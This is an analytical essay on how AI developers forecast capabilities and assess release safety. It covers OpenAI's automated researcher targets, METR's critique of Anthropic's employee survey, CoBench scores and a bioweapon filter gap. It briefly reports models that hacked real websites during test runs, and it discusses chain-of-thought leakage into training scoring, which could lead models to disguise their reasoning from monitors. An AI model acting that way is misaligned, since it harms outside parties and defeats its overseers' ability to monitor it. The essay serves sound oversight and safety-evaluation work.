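In March, six months before the claim, Pachocki described the intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) as a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". So OpenAI did not invent that part of the definition in September to suit its results.

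The other elements changed, though. On the livestream, Pachocki had described interns that would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. Altman said on X the same day that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The September definition includes neither acceleration nor GPUs. OpenAI's announcement does include evidence of acceleration, mainly rising numbers of experiments and staff impressions, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown.

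In the spring, an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had reached the milestone. He said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work by itself and how specific its instructions have to be, but he gave no number for either (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He also said that the growth of coding tools was a clear signal that the company was on track, which is hard to assess without a more precise definition of the milestone.

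OpenAI publicly described the intern but gave no criteria for deciding whether it had been achieved, though it may have had a stricter test internally. A usable rule would have specified a set of tasks, the share the system had to complete, how much help it could have and who would judge the results. Pre-registering that rule in October 2025 would have made any later change visible.

OpenAI's March 2028 goal is not yet due, but the company has already loosened its wording. In 2025 Pachocki described a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger projects autonomously. In September 2026 OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision", which could be a very different system. OpenAI still has time to publish a test of whether it has met the goal, and it could use one developed by others, such as InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI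 R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from that evaluation and concludes that, so far, AI cannot.

### Turning Anthropic's dates into a forecast

Anthropic has used language closer to a forecast, but with varying confidence. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in autumn 2025, compares three versions of the claim. In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited an essay by Dario Amodei. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei was less confident still in his essay, where he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

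Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on tasks for days or weeks. The Redwood post's author tried to make this testable. On this reading, powerful AI should be able to automate practically all AI research and development, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. Anthropic gave no probability, so the author assumed it meant about 50%, and gave a personal estimate of about 6%.

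Because July 2027 was far off, the author also worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and would do practically all of their work by December. The author expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026, but wrote that reaching the June milestones would raise the 6% estimate to perhaps 15%. Stating this in advance lets readers check whether a forecaster responds to new evidence.

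Progress seems to have been faster than the author expected. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's speed-up refers to overall research progress. The Redwood post's figures are for engineers' productivity, which has to rise by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress, because engineering is only one part of research. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and the July 2027 deadline hasn't passed, but 6% looks too low as a current estimate.

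Choosing what to measure is also difficult, because a forecast can come true without the change that people cared about. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Redwood author believed this had not happened, but also thought that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

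Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the clearest forecast of anyone at these two companies. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he put the chance of automated AI research at 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. He defined it as a frontier model that can autonomously train its own successor. He gave the lower figure for 2027 because he thinks AI research needs some creativity that models had not yet shown when he wrote in May. Readers can't tell from one outcome whether 60% was right, but they could check Clark's calibration if he made 20 such forecasts.

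| Who and when | Event | Date | Probability | Rule for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | None ("plausible") | No public pass mark; OpenAI judged it met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None ("plausible") | None published |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None ("we expect" or "could") | A description only |
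| Redwood Research, autumn 2025 | Powerful AI, as redefined in the post | Early 2027 | About 6% | Wrong if AI obviously lacks all three abilities by July 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor alone | End of 2028 | About 60% | A one-sentence definition |

### How a published date pulls on later estimates

Once a company has announced a date, everyone who later makes a forecast has seen it. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment described in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

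Anchoring can affect forecasters who have no stake in the outcome. An outsider with no shares and no launch date to meet can still start from "March 2028" and adjust too little. A company that assigns its forecasting to disinterested people therefore also has to consider what those people have already heard.

The effect also appears in software estimation, which is much closer to the work of an AI developer. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (2005), Aranda and Easterbrook asked people how long it would take to build a system from a written specification. Some read a guess of 2 months from a manager who admitted having no relevant experience, and others read a guess of 20 months. The average estimate in the 20-month group was more than double that in the 2-month group.

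Software estimators often hear how much work the customer hopes a project will take. In *The impact of customer expectation on software development effort estimates*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) tested how this figure affects estimates. They told the estimators that the customer knew too little for the figure to be informative. The estimates still moved strongly towards it, and the estimators tended to think it had affected them little or not at all. So telling a team to ignore the launch date probably won't keep it from influencing their forecast, and asking them whether it did probably won't reveal the influence.

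The effect may be weaker in ordinary business. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Some received specifications with misleading details, such as a client's unrealistic hope for a low cost. These details had much smaller effects than similar ones had in laboratories. Companies that regularly estimate such projects can presumably compare them with past jobs. Forecasts of AI capabilities may be more vulnerable because there are no past automated researchers to compare with, though these experiments did not test that.

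A target can also push a forecast later. If a researcher would have said early 2027 but has heard about a March 2028 target for a year, she may settle on late 2027. For safety planning, a forecast that is too late is worse than one that is too early, because the safeguards would come after the capability.

### Why a target is still evidence

Hiding the target from forecasters deprives them of real evidence. Clark uses such evidence in his argument. He notes that OpenAI has set a date for its research intern, that several start-ups also aim to automate AI research, and that the industry is putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies with this goal. He concludes that "we should surely expect at least some progress". A forecaster who knew none of this would miss one of the main reasons to expect the capability.

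A target can justify changing the forecast in two ways. Management may move people and computing power to the project to meet it, which makes success more likely. The target may also reveal something that management knows and the forecaster doesn't, such as an unpublished result.

How much a forecaster can learn from a target depends on how management chooses it. Suppose she puts the chance of a system arriving by a certain date at 40%. She thinks management would have chosen that date as its target 80% of the time if the system will be ready by then, and 50% of the time if it won't. Learning of the target should multiply her odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises her probability from 40% to about 52%. If management would set the same target whether or not the system will be ready, to spur effort, her probability should stay at 40%. Altman has admitted that OpenAI has badly missed goals before,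 which is a reason to think the company is closer to this second situation.

Spending also has diminishing returns. The Redwood author estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. Doubling a project's budget should therefore cut the remaining time in the forecast by less than half.

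Planners could also count the same evidence twice. Clark's 60% forecast rests partly on the companies' goals, so a planner at OpenAI who treated it as independent support for the March 2028 date would be using the company's target as evidence for itself.

### Forecasting before and after seeing the target

A company can ask its forecasters for a blind forecast before they see the target and an informed forecast afterwards. The informed forecast can use the information in the target, and the company can compare the two to measure how much the target shifted the forecast.

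1. Someone who doesn't own the target writes the question and its resolution criteria, and leaves out the target date.
2. The forecasters receive the evidence, such as test results and records of past projects, along with an assumed plan: for example, that staff and computing power stay at their present level.
3. Working separately, each forecaster gives the dates by which she thinks there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the event will have happened. The organiser stores these answers where nobody can edit them.
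4. The organiser reveals the new budget and staffing, and each forecaster revises her dates.
5. The organiser reveals the target date and the reasons for it. Each forecaster revises her dates again and writes down what she learned that justifies any change.
6. The people who make the decision receive the target, the blind forecast and the informed forecast. The company keeps both forecasts and scores them when the result is known.

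Showing forecasters the budget before the target date helps to identify why their forecast changes. If it changes when they see the budget, they are responding to resources. If it changes only when they see the date, they should be able to point to a fact they hadn't known. If they can't, anchoring or a wish to please management is the more likely explanation.

The question in step 3 has to ask for dates, because "How likely is it by March 2028?" would reveal the target. If the forecasters find percentiles awkward, they can instead give the probability that the capability will have arrived by the end of each quarter over the next five years, so that the target date doesn't stand out.

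None of the experiments above tested this whole procedure, and no AI developer is publicly known to use it. Its advantages are that it takes a few hours and leaves a record. Its main weakness is that staff often already know the target. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, can now make a blind forecast about March 2028. The company could still collect forecasts before it sets its next target, or ask about something that has no target, such as the share of a fixed set of three-day tasks that agents will complete in July 2027. It could also ask outsiders who have not heard an internal date, after checking their past accuracy.

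### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a system that can complete, without help, at least half of 200 research tasks that would each take a person three days. In December 2026, its forecasters make their blind forecast without knowing that management has chosen 1 June 2028 as its target date. Management then tells them that it will double the project's computing power, and they change their forecast dates. When management finally reveals the target date, they don't change them again.

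| | Blind forecast | Informed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by | 1 March 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 1 December 2028 | 1 September 2028 |
| 75% chance by | 1 June 2030 | 1 January 2030 |
| Chance of meeting the 1 June 2028 target | 33% | 41% |

The figures in the last row assume that the probability rises steadily between the neighbouring dates. In the blind forecast, it rises from 25% to 50% over the nine months from March to December. The target falls three months into that period, so the chance of meeting it is 25% plus a third of 25 points, or about 33%. In the informed forecast, the target falls five months into an eight-month period, so the chance is about 41%. The forecasters could also state the probability directly once they know the target, and a large difference from the calculated figure would be worth discussing.

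Management can keep the June target, but should tell the board that the chance of meeting it is 41%. Other departments should plan around other dates. Finance, for example, might assume January 2030 when it works out how long the company's cash must last, since there is still a one-in-four chance that the system won't exist by then.

The safety team has the opposite problem. If it plans to have safeguards ready on the target date, there is a 41% chance that the capability arrives first. Having them ready by 1 January 2028 reduces that chance to 25%, which may still be too high for a dangerous capability. If the safeguards take 12 months to build, the team has to start next month to meet even that date. Someone told only that the June target was "ambitious" might have thought there was plenty of time.

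If the informed forecast had instead put the 50% date at exactly 1 June 2028, the target date, the organiser should have been suspicious. Forecasters can reach the target date by honest reasoning, but they should be able to explain why the extra computing power made a six-month difference.

### What the EU asks developers to estimate

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for something close to a forecast of when a capability will arrive. The code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories divide the most serious risks into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. They also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

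Under this wording, the company should report what it expects, so a target date alone would not be a proper answer. Signatories have to justify their estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They may use time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other developers.

The requirement has gaps. A signatory can give a range, such as "between mid-2027 and 2029", without a probability, so nobody can check its calibration. The measure doesn't specify who at the company should make the estimate, or require that person to work without knowing the company's targets. It also covers only the risk tiers, so it requires a date for an automated researcher only if the developer has included that ability in one of them. The estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see no more than a summary. But a signatory could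 submit its informed forecast as the estimate and include the blind forecast in the justification, which would let the AI Office see how much the company's plans had changed the forecast.

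## Judging whether a model is safe enough to release

After training a model, a company has to decide whether the model already has a dangerous capability, often with a launch approaching. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR later obtained the survey questions and discussed them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so outsiders know far more about this judgment than about most similar ones.

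### Sixteen employees and one question

Developers usually look for dangerous abilities by giving a model a fixed set of tasks. If the model fails most of them, the company can conclude that it lacks the ability. If the model passes nearly all of them, the test is saturated, which means it can't distinguish a model slightly above the test's level from one far above it. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6 (the document on testing that it publishes with each release) that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" (quoted in LifeArchitect's *The Memo*, 2026). The company therefore asked its staff about the model's abilities.

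The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it work through long tasks). Answering it required a forecast, because nobody had made those improvements yet. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic messaged the employees whose answers implied higher risk directly to ask them to clarify. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Four of the five ended up below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

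Anthropic then wrote in its risk report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, counting a missing answer as a "no". METR called this a significant issue. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even the corrected result supports only a weak conclusion. In the risk report's summary, Anthropic described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. In the detailed section, which METR quotes, the company wrote only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. If every respondent had seen a 45% chance of the model replacing a junior colleague within three months, the survey would have recorded them all as "unlikely", even though they would not have called the model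 "far from" doing so.

### METR's objections

METR's main complaint about the survey was this lowest option. Suppose 16 people each think there is a 1% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. All of them choose "unlikely", and they would all make the same choice if they each thought the chance was 40%. If the company is willing to release the model at a 5% chance but not at 10%, it can't use this result to decide.

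The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was a tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and the opening lines described employees' answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that tier. METR did not consider it inappropriate to mention this purpose, but thought doing so could plausibly make people somewhat more likely to rule the tier out. Employees who knew the policy would have known that a high answer might lead to expensive safeguards. The key question was also in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents saw what the company expected before they answered.

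METR raised the selective follow-up as a minor issue because people might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

Selective follow-up can distort the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose a quarter of the people in each group misread the question and would have given the opposite answer if they had understood it. Then about one of the five high answers is a false alarm (1.25 on average), and about three of the 11 low answers are missed warnings (2.75). Rechecking only the high answers removes the false alarm but leaves the missed warnings.

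| | High answers | Low answers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 |
| After rechecking only the high answers | 3.75 | 12.25 |
| After rechecking everyone | 6.5 | 9.5 |

In this example, the partial recheck makes the model look less dangerous than it did at first, but a full recheck would make it look more dangerous.

In the real survey, all five people who gave high answers dropped them during the follow-up. If that many people had misunderstood the question, some of the 11 who gave low answers had probably misunderstood it too. If the five had changed their minds on reflection, some of the 11 might have done the same if asked to reflect. Anthropic could reply that the confusion mostly raised answers, because a person who imagines an easier threshold will answer too high. That may be true, but the company could only have found out by asking the other 11.

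METR also thought the sample was small. Suppose one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model could do the job. The chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is 0.9^16, or about 19%. All 16 participants could therefore agree even if there were a fair amount of disagreement in the company. This would be more likely if the organisers had chosen people with similar views or little experience of the model. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access participants had and for how long.

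The survey question also covered only full replacement, a problem that a larger survey would not have solved. METR argued that AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously without meeting Anthropic's definition of full automation if they wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic also used the finding about AI research to rate the risk from automated research in every field, so METR wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields.

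### A correct rating on inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR considered meaningful evidence. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It published this even though its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication.

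The people who approved the release in February could not have known what months of public use would show. As far as anyone can tell, they were right, but that is weak evidence that the survey was a good way to decide. If the true chance of a dangerous capability had been 30%, they would still have had a 70% chance of being right.

In Anthropic's defense, its researchers work with the models every day and see mistakes that no test records, so they may already have known that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior colleague's job. The survey would then have only recorded what they all knew. But in that case, most of them would have readily answered "1%", and the company could have had much stronger evidence by adding that option to the form.

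### Redesigning the survey

A better survey would take a few days longer to prepare. Steps 2, 3 and 5 below include METR's recommendations, and the others address the problems described above.

1. **Define the job.** The organiser lists 20 pieces of work that entry-level researchers finished last quarter. A replacement is a system that could have done at least 18 of them with no more help than a new employee gets.
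2. **Use neutral wording.** The title could be "What can Opus 4.6 do?" Employees may still guess why the company is asking, but the form no longer suggests an answer.
3. **Choose the respondents.** The organiser randomly picks perhaps 50 people who have used the model for at least 20 hours, leaves out anyone responsible for the launch, and records what access each person had.
4. **Check that they understand the threshold.** Each person reads descriptions of two imaginary systems, one clearly above the threshold and one clearly below it, and says which is which. This catches misreadings in both directions before anyone has given an answer that the company might like or dislike.
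5. **Ask for a percentage.** METR suggested either this or an extra option for "very unlikely (<1% chance)". The percentage is better, because with the extra option a person who thinks 2% and a person who thinks 49% would still give the same answer.
6. **Ask about acceleration separately.** A model that can't replace anyone may still make the whole research group much faster.
7. **Follow up with everyone.** Someone who hasn't seen the answers sends all the respondents the same written questions. If that takes too long, the organiser can follow up with a random selection from the whole group.
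8. **Report every answer.** The people who decide on the release see the first answers, the revised answers and the reasons for any changes. A missing answer counts as missing.
9. **Look again after three months.** The company records whether anyone managed to build such a system from the model.

Suppose the company gets 48 usable answers. Thirty-six people give 2%, nine give 20% and three give 60%. The median is 2% and the average is 9%. Under the old format, the company would have sent messages to the three people at 60% and learned that the other 45 thought it unlikely, but not that nine of those 45 put it at 20%.

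The three people at 60% may have misjudged the model, or they may be the only ones who have given it a difficult research project and watched it succeed. Choosing between the median and the average won't settle which is true, so the organiser should circulate their reasons without their names and let everyone revise their estimates. The company also needs to decide before the survey what it will do with the result, so that it can't pick whichever statistic permits the launch. For example, it could require a longer practical trial before release if the average is above 5%.

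### Why self-reports need a measured check

Careful wording can't help people report what they don't know. METR doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their work, because it had compared such judgments with measurements.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR described a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

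These figures are out of date as a measure of AI, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. When METR repeated the exercise with newer tools, its estimates pointed to a speed-up. The new data, which METR mentioned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), were hard to interpret. Many programmers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study, so the measured benefit was probably too small. The 2025 trial is still useful evidence about self-reports, because the programmers had just done the work and were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

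Their mistake made AI look more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would overestimate Opus 4.6 and raise false alarms, whereas a safety team most fears underestimating a model. The trial shows that people's impressions of AI can be far from the truth, but it doesn't show that the survey understated the danger. A company can't assume that such errors will always be in the cautious direction.

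Anthropic's own figures seem to have a similar problem. In the system card for Opus 4.6, estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. At the low end, a person gets 1.3 times as much done, and at the high end, eight times. Some of this difference may be real, because a model helps more with some jobs than with others. But the range is too wide for a reader to tell whether the model has improved research slightly or transformed it.

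A company could check its survey by giving the model the 20 pieces of work from step 1. Researchers would grade the results without knowing whether a person or the model produced each one. If the staff predicted that the model could complete five of the tasks and it completes 14, the company should distrust their percentages as well. Such a trial can take weeks, so the company should run it regularly instead of waiting for a launch. METR also recommended tracking measures that might show a change earlier, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms and its spending on the inputs to AI research.

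### CoBench and the August rating

By August 2026 Anthropic had added a measured test, CoBench, which it included in its new risk report. The model has to find the root causes of problems from the company's past research that its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and an unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2, 62.8%.

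CoBench avoids several of the survey's faults. The problems have known answers, so a researcher's hopes can't change the score, and 62.8% is much more informative than "unlikely". If the next model scores 75%, readers will see that the company's safety margin is shrinking.

However, Model 2's 62.8% is a score on only the harder problems, because Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Anyone who reads it as the share of Anthropic's research problems that Model 2 can diagnose will underestimate the model. For example, if the omitted problems made up 40% of the original collection and Model 2 could solve all of them, it would solve 40% plus 62.8% of the remaining 60%, or about 78% of the whole collection. This doesn't mean that Model 2 is close to the 85% mark, which applies to the harder set. The filter also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage compared with the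 other models, because it removed the problems on which that model did best.

The 85% mark is itself a judgment. Researchers also have to decide what to study and notice when a result is too good to be true, so a model could reach 85% at finding out why experiments failed and still be a poor substitute for a research team. Even at 70%, a model could speed up research dramatically if diagnosing problems had been the main thing slowing the team down. To judge the mark, a reader would want to know how well Anthropic's own researchers score on the same problems in a limited time.

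The question had also become easier for the company, partly because it had rewritten its threshold. In February it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. In August it argued that AI could not replace its entire research staff. Mowshowitz accepts that claim but calls it "a high bar", and notes that many engineers were starting to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. The company might have got a less comfortable answer if it had repeated its February question.

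Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence had weakened. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident" than before that progress had not yet doubled in speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. The company judged the new model to be "well below" its human researchers.

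Readers can't tell how much the risk rose from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz points out that these words have no strict definitions, so the choice between them depends partly on intuition. If Anthropic had said in February that "very low" meant a chance below 0.1% in the next year and "low" meant a chance below 1%, readers would know that the upper limit of its estimate had risen tenfold.

### What it means that nobody noticed a problem

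Safety assessments often rely on nobody having seen the model do something terrible, which is good evidence only if someone would have noticed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

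A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how likely the company's monitoring was to catch the problem. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the monitors report nothing. If they would have caught a real flaw 90% of the time, her probability should fall to about 1%. (The chance of a flaw that they miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the chance of no flaw is 0.9, so the answer is 0.01/0.91.) If they would have caught it only half the time, her probability should fall to about 5%. Two people who agree on everything the company observed can therefore still disagree fivefold about the risk. A risk report should state the assumed detection rate and preferably base it on tests in which staff plant problems for the monitors to find.

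### When the launch date comes first

The people who assess a model may also have too little time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week before the launch that May (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test*). According to people familiar with the process, staff felt pressed to finish quickly, and the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

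Both accounts could be accurate. The testers may have completed every test on their list, and a week may have been enough for a model of that ability. But the launch date made a worrying result harder to report than a reassuring one, because a tester who found a problem on the sixth day would have had to ask for a delay to an event that the whole company was expecting. People in that position may read an ambiguous result generously, or decide not to run the additional test that would settle it. The experiments on wishful thinking in the second section suggest that people need time to gather more evidence if they are to correct a hopeful judgment.

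Deadlines also affect models that the public never sees. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but wanted to use it internally. According to Mowshowitz, it first held a review that was much shorter than the full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among important people in the company. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model because the final version had only just finished training. As a precaution, Anthropic first used the model only in places with better controls. Still, staff come to depend on a model once it is running inside a company, and somebody then has to justify withdrawing it.

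A company can reduce this pressure by asking its testers for a forecast before it chooses a launch date. Suppose they see a 50% chance of finishing the tests within ten working days of receiving the final model, and an 80% chance within 18. A launch planned for the tenth day then has at best a 50% chance of going ahead with complete tests. Management may still choose that date, but it should avoid booking anything it can't cancel.

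Before testing starts, the testers should also list the tests that must be finished before anyone can approve the release. If they later drop one, they should record who made the decision, why, and how many days remained before the launch. After a few releases, the company can check whether its testers drop more tests when the date is close, and whether results from the last two days before launch were reassuring more often than earlier ones. More reassuring late results could have an innocent explanation, since teams fix problems as they go, but they would be a reason to have someone outside the launch team reread the late results.

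## Predicting whether safeguards and safety research will succeed

When a company rates a model safe to release, it usually relies on its safeguards, so the rating is partly a forecast that they will work. Its plans for later models also depend on a forecast that safety research will produce new methods in time for those models. Anthropic has published enough about its own failures and dates to test both kinds of forecast.

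### A filter that was off for eleven months

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It later discovered that these classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many of the vendors could not have screened out even less sophisticated attackers.

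The cause was a flag meant only for internal traffic. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have spotted the problem by reading the logs.

To find out what the contractors had asked, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk.

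That is probably right, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. If one of the transcripts was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, the chance that staff read it is about 8%.

Anthropic then corrected its first risk report. In February it had rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low", without considering the feedback platforms. In August it revised that rating to "low" and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry, and suspects that anyone who reports beating the filters may have gone around them instead.

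The February rating relied on the claims that the classifiers stopped dangerous requests and that the requests went through the classifiers. Anthropic had paid hundreds of outsiders to test the first claim by attacking the classifiers. It had apparently not checked the second on these platforms, so it had no basis for confidence there, however good the classifiers were. The lack of alarms was not evidence of safety either, because the monitors would have caught practically nothing with the logging off. A company can easily check coverage by using every route to the model each week to send a test request that the classifier should block.

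None of this proves wishful thinking, because an engineer can set a flag for a good reason and not realise who else's traffic carries it. Proof would require evidence that staff looked less hard because they hoped the filter was on. The fact that the error made the company too confident is only weak evidence. Nearly all the safeguard errors that companies discover have that effect, since a filter that works better than expected causes no incident for anyone to investigate.

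The company's record with repairs is a better reason for caution. Anthropic tries to keep a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering, out of the scoring during training, because a model scored on its reasoning might learn to disguise it. In passages from the August report that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company estimates that the reasoning leaked into the scoring in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis". The next time an engineer reports that the leaks are fixed, her colleagues should first consider how often such reports have been correct.

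### The planning fallacy

Forecasts of when research will finish are prone to the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and they took 56 days. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

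The students had mostly pictured themselves doing the work, without allowing for unplanned problems such as an illness or a broken computer. In another of the paper's experiments, recalling how earlier assignments had gone did not remove students' optimism unless they also had to explain how that experience applied to the current assignment.

Wanting to finish early can make this bias worse, though the bias is distinct from wishful thinking. In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) offered some people money for solving word puzzles quickly. Those people predicted that they would finish sooner than the others did, but they didn't work any faster. A bonus for meeting a target date could have the same effect on a safety team.

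Research is also riskier than a thesis. Nearly every thesis gets finished eventually, but a new method for finding flaws in a model may never work. Adding a few months to the forecast completion date doesn't account for that chance of failure.

### What happened to Anthropic's safety goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is an unusually good record for testing such forecasts because its goals have dates. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording. The table gives the first date the company published for each goal and the goal's status on 19 October 2026.

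| Goal | First target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March, three days early |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | 15 May 2026 | Postponed on 5 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved" by then |
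| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as completed on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | Completed 30 September |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October, 87 days early |
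| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added in October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | New in October |

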